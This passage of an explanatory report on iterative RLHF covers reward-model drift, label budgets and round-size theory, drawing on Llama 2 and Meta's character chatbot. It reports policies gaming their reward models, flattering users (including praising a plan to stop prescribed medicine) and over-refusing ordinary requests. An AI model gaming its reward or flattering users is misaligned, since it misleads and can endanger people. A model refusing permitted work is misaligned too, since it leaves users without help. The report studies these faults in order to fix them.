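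By the end of the project, crowdworkers preferred the assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that this figure probably doesn't represent performance on real work. It also doesn't show how much the retraining rounds helped, since the assistant was compared with people, not with an earlier version of itself.

### Llama 2 from version to version

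Meta tracked the five RLHF versions of Llama 2 by comparing their answers with those of ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5). When Meta's own reward models judged the answers, Llama 2 won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety from version 3 on. These reward models had guided its training, so their scores could easily have been biased towards it. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the comparisons.

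Human raters judged Llama 2 less favorably than GPT-4 did. In a separate evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from GPT-4 because the prompts differed. The human evaluation also contained no coding or reasoning prompts, and raters judged only the final answer in each conversation.

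The evidence that each version improved on the last therefore comes mostly from AI judges, while the human evidence is mainly about the end result. As a precaution, Meta scored answers with a second reward model trained on public data and saw no sign that this model and its own were diverging. It also had both the new and previous versions write answers for the next batch of human comparisons. As at Anthropic, these comparisons also showed which version people preferred.

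Several things besides the reward model improved over the same period. The weekly batches grew, labellers wrote harder prompts, and Meta, which had used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning through version 4, then added PPO. Reward model accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended. This suggests that further comparisons would have helped, but it does not show whether they had to come from the newest policy.

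### Engagement with Meta's character chatbot

Nie and colleagues provide evidence from more rounds and from real users. They made seven versions of the character chatbot before its public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. Before launch, people preferred version 3 to GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons and version 7 to GPT-4o in 46.2%.

People preferred each new version to the one before it in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, but such small gains can add up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, going from 37.4% to 46.2% in four steps requires each version to beat its predecessor about 52.3% of the time, which fits the human results. As at Anthropic, the reward model's predictions were too high, at 53.6% to 57.6%.

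After launch, the team tested each new version for a week on randomly chosen users, usually giving 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. Seven of the eight versions increased both engagement breadth and engagement depth, though not every increase was statistically significant. The exception was version 12, which had overoptimised its reward model. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

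The team also tested some individual changes. This table sets them beside the results for three whole versions:

| Change | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|
| Version 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| Version 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| Version 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| Images when users ask for them (version 9) | +1.7% | Not given |
| Unprompted images, along with other changes (version 10) | +2.1% | Not given |
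| GRPO instead of an online form of DPO | +1.52% | Not given |
| Recent training prompts instead of older ones | +1.6% | +10.6% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the new versions caused the increases, but each version combined many changes. One was image generation, a new feature that had little to do with correcting the reward model's coverage. The team also changed the training algorithm, the prompts and the fine-tuning data, and made narrow fixes. They never tested two versions that differed only in whether the reward model had learned from the latest comparisons. The results therefore support the whole process of repeated data collection, training and testing, but they don't show how much the new preference data contributed on its own.

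The weekly tests may also miss longer-term effects. A character's new manner might lead users to chat more for a week before they lose interest. Nie and colleagues report that overall engagement kept growing for nine months, but they say model updates don't account for all of that growth.

Engagement depth can rise when total use falls, because it averages only over people who used the product. Suppose 50 people chat for two minutes each and 50 chat for ten, for an average of six minutes. If a new version drives away ten of the light users and changes nothing else, the average rises by 7%, although total use falls from 600 minutes to 580. This probably didn't happen at Meta, where breadth, which counts everyone in the test group, usually rose too, but the possibility is still a reason to report both measures.

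Version 7 of the chatbot scored lower than the Llama 3 model of the same size on benchmarks of difficult mathematics problems (50.5% versus 68.0%) and programming (66.6% versus 86.0%). The focus on social chat is a likelier cause than the number of rounds, because most benchmark scores held steady or improved between versions 2 and 7. The lower scores may be acceptable for a product meant for casual conversation.

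More engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit. Engagement may rise because people enjoy the conversations, or because the characters flatter them and they find it hard to stop. Nie and colleagues also tracked some things that users plausibly want. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Over all 15 versions, unnecessary refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean the characters had become kinder, more flattering, or both.

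## Deciding which update is due

Before choosing between a narrow fix and a full round, a developer has to find out how badly the reward model is failing and on which prompts. The developer can check some warning signs using only computing time. If these signs suggest a problem, the developer can buy a few hundred new human labels to confirm it, and more labels to find out which prompts it affects.

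### Warning signs that need no new labels

Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimisation by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored the answers with both. The two scores should rise together if a policy is improving. If it is exploiting quirks of the reward model it trains against, the other reward model should mostly not reward them, because it was trained on different labels.

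The two scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they separated, and the reward model used in training gave the higher scores. The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the scores eventually separated every time. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Chance is enough to produce such quirks. Suppose one half of the data contains 40 pairs in which only one answer ends with a question, and people don't care either way. The reward model will still typically learn a bonus or penalty of about 0.3 points for a closing question. Among hundreds of such features, it will overrate some by 0.6 points or more, and the policy can learn to use them. A reward model trained on the other half of the data will have different chance errors, so on average it will give those features no bonus.

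The split-half test misses faults that both halves share. If labellers chose the flattering answer 69% of the time throughout the data, both reward models score flattering answers about 0.8 higher, and both scores rise as the policy learns to flatter. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. A gap between the scores is good evidence of overoptimisation, but its absence is only weak evidence that the reward model is sound. They consider it more rigorous to have people compare snapshots of the policy from several points in training, which is slower and more expensive.

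Developers can also compare the reward model's scores for the policy's current answers with its scores for the answers people labelled. Bai and colleagues did this separately for ordinary requests and for prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, after their policies became too cautious. On the provocative prompts, the policy's answers scored near the top of the range in the labelled data, where few comparisons supported the scores. On ordinary requests, they scored well inside the range, so overoptimisation had affected only harmlessness.

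Version 12 of Meta's character chatbot showed a clear warning sign of this kind. For each version, Nie and colleagues measure how often a reward model prefers its answer to the previous version's answer to the same prompt. They calculate this win rate separately for user traffic and for internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, above the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

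Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic behind the reward model's training data. In the text, they describe the two win rates as measured on different traffic, but in a figure caption they describe two reward models trained on different traffic. They now treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning. They also aim for a reward model win rate of 60% and try to keep it below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again.

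The ceiling rests on one failure among eight released versions, so 65% is a rule of thumb for this product. A win rate measures how often the new answer scores higher, not by how much. If new answers score 0.4 points higher on average and the differences are normally distributed, the new version wins 60% of comparisons when the standard deviation is 1.6 and 71% when it is 0.73. Other developers would therefore have to set a ceiling from their own past releases. The gap between two win rates probably transfers better to other products, since it doesn't depend on one exact threshold.

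### How many fresh labels a check needs

The developer can confirm a problem by sampling current prompts at random, having people compare two current answers to each, and counting how often the reward model agrees with them. Suppose the reward model used to agree with 72% of labels and now agrees with 57% of 200 fresh ones. The margin of error is about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point drop. Nie and colleagues' September reward model lost about 15 points of accuracy on static data collected less than four weeks later.

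Smaller falls take many more labels to detect. If accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁, the number of labels that gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% significance threshold, is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

| Accuracy falls from 72% to | Fresh labels needed |
|---|---|
| 57% | 75 |
| 62% | 170 |
| 67% | 650 |
| 69% | 1,800 |
| 71% | 16,000 |

With 200 labels, the chance of detecting a 15-point fall in accuracy is over 99%. Detecting a three-point fall takes about 1,800 labels if the developer knows the old accuracy exactly. If the old figure also comes from a sample, each sample needs about 3,600. Slightly harder pairs can also lower accuracy by three points without any fault in the reward model, so the developer may not be able to act on the result. For a routine check, it seems sensible to buy 200 labels and look only for large falls.

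A check of this size will usually miss a narrow fault. If a fault lowers accuracy by 15 points on a tenth of prompts, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, a drop that takes about 7,100 random labels to detect. Developers are more likely to find such faults through complaints, expert testers or automatic counts of features such as emojis. They should then sample the suspected prompts directly.

Finding which kinds of prompt have a problem takes more labels than detecting that there is one. If 200 labels are divided among ten kinds of prompt, each gets 20, which gives a margin of error of about 22 points. Testing ten groups at the usual 5% significance threshold also creates a 40% chance that at least one appears to have changed when none has. With a stricter threshold of 0.5% for each group, it takes about 125 labels to detect a 15-point fall in one group, or 1,250 for all ten. The developer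 can therefore start with 200 random labels and buy the larger, evenly divided sample only if the first one shows a problem.

Comparing two reward models, such as the old one and a corrected one, takes fewer labels. Pairs that both models rank the same way count equally for each, so people only need to judge the pairs the models rank differently. If the models differ on 20% of pairs and the corrected model is right on 57.5% of those, it is three percentage points more accurate overall. About 350 labels on the disputed pairs would then give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

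### Matching the update to the fault

The best guide to which update is due is how the reward model's accuracy varies across kinds of prompt. The table shows this accuracy in three invented cases, with 250 fresh labels for each kind of prompt and a margin of error of about six points.

| Kind of prompt | Before | One nameable fault | Fall across most groups | Harmful fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
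| Feedback on writing | 72% | 56% | 60% | 71% |
| Factual questions | 74% | 73% | 65% | 73% |
| Summaries | 71% | 72% | 61% | 70% |
| Coding | 73% | 72% | 70% | 74% |
| Personal advice | 70% | 68% | 58% | 69% |
| Health questions | 71% | 70% | 60% | 52% |

A narrow fix is due when developers can trace a fall in accuracy to one specific fault. Suppose accuracy has fallen only for feedback on writing. The developers divide the 250 pairs on that subject according to whether exactly one answer opens with praise. On the 125 pairs where it does, the reward model is right 41% of the time. On the other 125, it is right 71% of the time, about the same as before, so flattery accounts for the fall. Collecting 20,000 new comparisons on every subject would spend most of the money on prompts that the reward model still handles well.

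The people who label the data for checking the reward model need explicit guidelines about flattery, even if the original labellers had none. Otherwise they may prefer the same flattering responses that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model's accuracy will look normal.

**A fall across most groups.** In the next column, accuracy has fallen by 9 to 12 points in five of the six groups. The developers sort the errors by praise, length, lists and expressed confidence, but none of these features accounts for more than a small part of the fall, so a narrow fix would have nothing definite to correct.

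Before paying for a full round, the team should rule out a change in the labels by having the current labellers judge 200 held-out old pairs again. If the reward model still agrees with about 72% of those judgements, neither the labellers nor the guidelines have changed enough to explain the fall. To rule out harder pairs, the team should also check that labellers agree with one another as often as before. If agreement has held in both checks, the reward model's training data probably doesn't cover current answers well enough, and a full round is due. In the meantime, adapting the model without new labels might recover some accuracy, and the team can use the same fresh labels to test whether it has.

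The fault in the last column is harmful. The assistant has begun to congratulate users who say they plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the reward model scores those answers highly. Suppose this produces 500 bad answers a day. If a narrow fix takes five days to reach users and a full round takes 20, waiting for the full round means 10,000 bad answers instead of 2,500. Restoring an earlier version of the assistant that lacks the fault would be faster still, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

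A full round should follow even if the fix works. An unexpected harmful fault suggests training has led the policy to give answers nobody has compared, and some of those answers may have other faults. The team also had little time to test the urgent fix, so it may have side effects or miss the same fault in different wording. The new round should include extra health questions, with guidelines that describe a good answer as well as a bad one.

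The overly cautious policies that Bai and colleagues trained fit this scheme only partly. The fault affected one group of prompts, which would suggest a narrow fix, but the preference data lacked good replies for the reward model to learn from. Before planning a narrow fix, developers should check that their existing data, or rewritten versions of it, can supply the better reply in each pair. If not, they need new comparisons, though perhaps only on the affected prompts.

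Version 12 of Meta's chatbot also had both kinds of problem. It overused emojis, which was easy to identify, and the gap between its win rates suggested a more general mismatch between the reward model and the policy.

Some faults can wait for the next round. The chatbot wrongly refused more than 30% of requests in the internal evaluation in versions 5 and 6, but only about 20% by version 15. Nie and colleagues report that such spikes usually faded within a few versions as long as they kept measuring them. They also made targeted corrections, so it isn't clear how many of the faults ordinary retraining alone would have removed.

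A series of narrow fixes can justify a full round. If each fix has an independent one-in-ten chance of making some other fault worse, six fixes have a 47% chance of doing so at least once. Needing six fixes in a short period also suggests that the reward model has lost coverage in more places than anyone has identified.

Nie and colleagues use both kinds of update but do not compare them with the same number of labels. A direct test could start with one policy that has a known fault. One team would collect 10,000 labels on the fault, and another would collect 10,000 on random current prompts. After both had retrained, people would compare the two policies on prompts that trigger the fault and on ordinary ones. The targeted labels would probably do better on the known fault, but it is harder to predict which policy people would prefer overall.

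### A worked budget

The figures in this example are invented. A company can collect 1,000 labels a day for 60 days. After each batch, it needs four days to retrain and test, while the labellers do other work. The assistant also gets small updates throughout, so each week 20% of the still-current labels go out of date because they concern answers it no longer gives.

| Plan | Labels per round | Total labels | Share of a round's labels still current at release | Current labels on day 60, all rounds pooled |
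|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 56,000 | 56,000 | 41% | 23,000 |
| Three rounds | 16,000 | 48,000 | 69% | 20,000 |
| Six rounds | 6,000 | 36,000 | 80% | 15,000 |
| Twelve rounds | 1,000 | 12,000 | 87% | 5,000 |

With a single round, the average label is 32 days old when the new policy reaches users, and most of the labels are out of date. Even so, this plan ends with the largest number of current labels, because the labellers lose only four days to retraining. Three rounds produce 13% fewer current labels, but users get improved versions on days 20, 40 and 60 instead of only on day 60. That seems worth it for most products. With twelve rounds, retraining takes up four days in every five, and the labellers collect too few labels to improve the policy much.

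Small rounds collect fewer labels here mainly because the labellers stop during retraining. If they kept working, every plan would collect close to 60,000 labels, though some would concern answers from a policy about to be replaced. The example treats out-of-date labels as useless, which is too harsh, since pooling old and new comparisons helped in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. It also leaves out the shift that each retraining causes, which makes part of the data out of date all at once.

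A narrow fix with 1,000 labels takes one day of labelling and four of retraining. In the three-round plan, it uses one of the 16 labelling days in a round, so the company can usually do both the fix and the round, and timing matters more than the labelling required. If someone notices the flattery on day 2, the fix can reach users on day 7, well before the round's update on day 20. If someone notices it on day 14, a separate fix would arrive only a day before that update. The company could then more simply add 1,000 targeted pairs to the current batch, unless the fault is harmful enough for one day to matter.

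### Theory on many small rounds or a few large ones

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) analyse a mathematical version of batched collection. In each round, the developer fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and finds the best policy for it under a KL penalty. That policy generates one answer to each prompt, and a second policy, chosen to explore, generates another. People then compare the two answers.

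The second policy looks for answers whose quality the existing labels leave uncertain. In the padding example, let one feature count extra sentences up to two and another count those beyond two. For a pair whose answers differ by k in only one feature, the uncertainty is

u = k / √(1 + sum of squared differences in that feature over all labelled pairs)

After 100 comparisons of no padding with two extra sentences, another such pair has an uncertainty of 2/√401, or 0.10. A pair with two extra sentences against five has an uncertainty of 3, because no label covers padding beyond the second sentence. Ten thousand more comparisons of the first kind would leave it at 3, while 100 comparisons of two extra sentences with five would reduce it to 0.10. The second policy should therefore write some heavily padded answers. The method limits how far the second policy can move from the first, and allows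 a larger KL divergence only when it yields enough information.

Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on how many labels this takes. Let d be the number of features that determine the true reward, and let ε be the acceptable shortfall from the best attainable value, counting the KL penalty. The bound asks for

labels per round: m = d / (γ²ε²)

rounds: the T beyond which T ≥ d log T

Here γ is a constant that gets smaller as the permitted scores become more extreme. The total number of labels grows roughly as d²/(γ²ε²). With ten features, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this gives 36 rounds of 25,000 labels. Halving ε raises each round to 100,000 labels but leaves the number of rounds at 36.

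The bound therefore requires larger rounds for greater precision and more rounds for a more complicated reward. The number of rounds depends on d because each new direction of uncertainty can surprise the developer only a limited number of times before the labels resolve it. If flattery is the only quality the labels leave uncertain, a few rounds should be enough. But if the policy keeps finding new ways to score highly with the reward model, one large batch from the current policy can't cover them all.

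The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that training finds exactly the best policy for each reward model. It also assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution, that labels arrive without delay, and that starting another round costs nothing. A real team has fixed costs for each round, so it should usually run fewer, larger rounds than a calculation without those costs suggests. The numbers aren't a practical plan either, because the bound omits constant factors and nobody knows d for human preferences.

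The bound also guarantees only that at least one of the policies will be good. It might not be the last one, so the method ends by using a validation set to choose among all of them. A newer policy can be worse than the one it replaces, as version 12 of Meta's chatbot was.

If the old data cover the kinds of answers that the best policy would write, the developer can skip the deliberate exploration and take the second answer from the starting policy. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large public data sets may provide this coverage, and point to Llama 2, which combined about 1.5 million public comparisons with 1.4 million new ones. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two Gemma chat models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.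 When policies differ this much, data from one probably cover very little of what the other writes.

Ye and colleagues also prove a batched result without the Bradley-Terry model. It allows preferences that no single score can represent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The number of rounds again depends on how complicated the preferences are, and the size of each round grows as 1/ε². So the general advice about rounds and batch sizes also holds without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

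A developer could also update the policy after every comparison instead of collecting large batches. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that does this, with a total shortfall over N comparisons that grows roughly as √N. The average shortfall therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and halving it takes about four times as many labels, as in the batched theory. On this measure, collecting labels in batches does not change how quickly precision improves with more labels. The bound on the total shortfall includes the factor e^(2r + r/β), where r limits the size of the reward. With r = 1 and β = 0.05, this factor is about 3.6 billion, so the bound can't be used to predict a label count. Ye and colleagues chose batches because updating a language model after every comparison would be too expensive.

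Experiments based on this theory support collecting new comparisons during training but give little guidance on the size of a round. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO in three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. It won 31.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 22.5% for one trained with DPO on a fixed data set. Ye and colleagues also used three rounds, with a method related to DPO, and raised the win rate on the same benchmark from 9.4% to 17.7%. In both projects, trained models supplied the preference labels that people would provide in a full round. The main results compare repeated collection with fixed data, so they don't show whether six rounds of 10,000 prompts would have done better than three of 20,000.

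Dong and colleagues also halved the training time by continuing from the latest policy in each round instead of restarting, while still measuring the KL penalty from the original model. They saw no loss of performance over three rounds. Wolf and colleagues' policies overoptimised when training continued this way, but their KL penalty was far weaker. A team that wants smaller, more frequent rounds could try Dong and colleagues' approach if it keeps earlier versions in case it has to go back.
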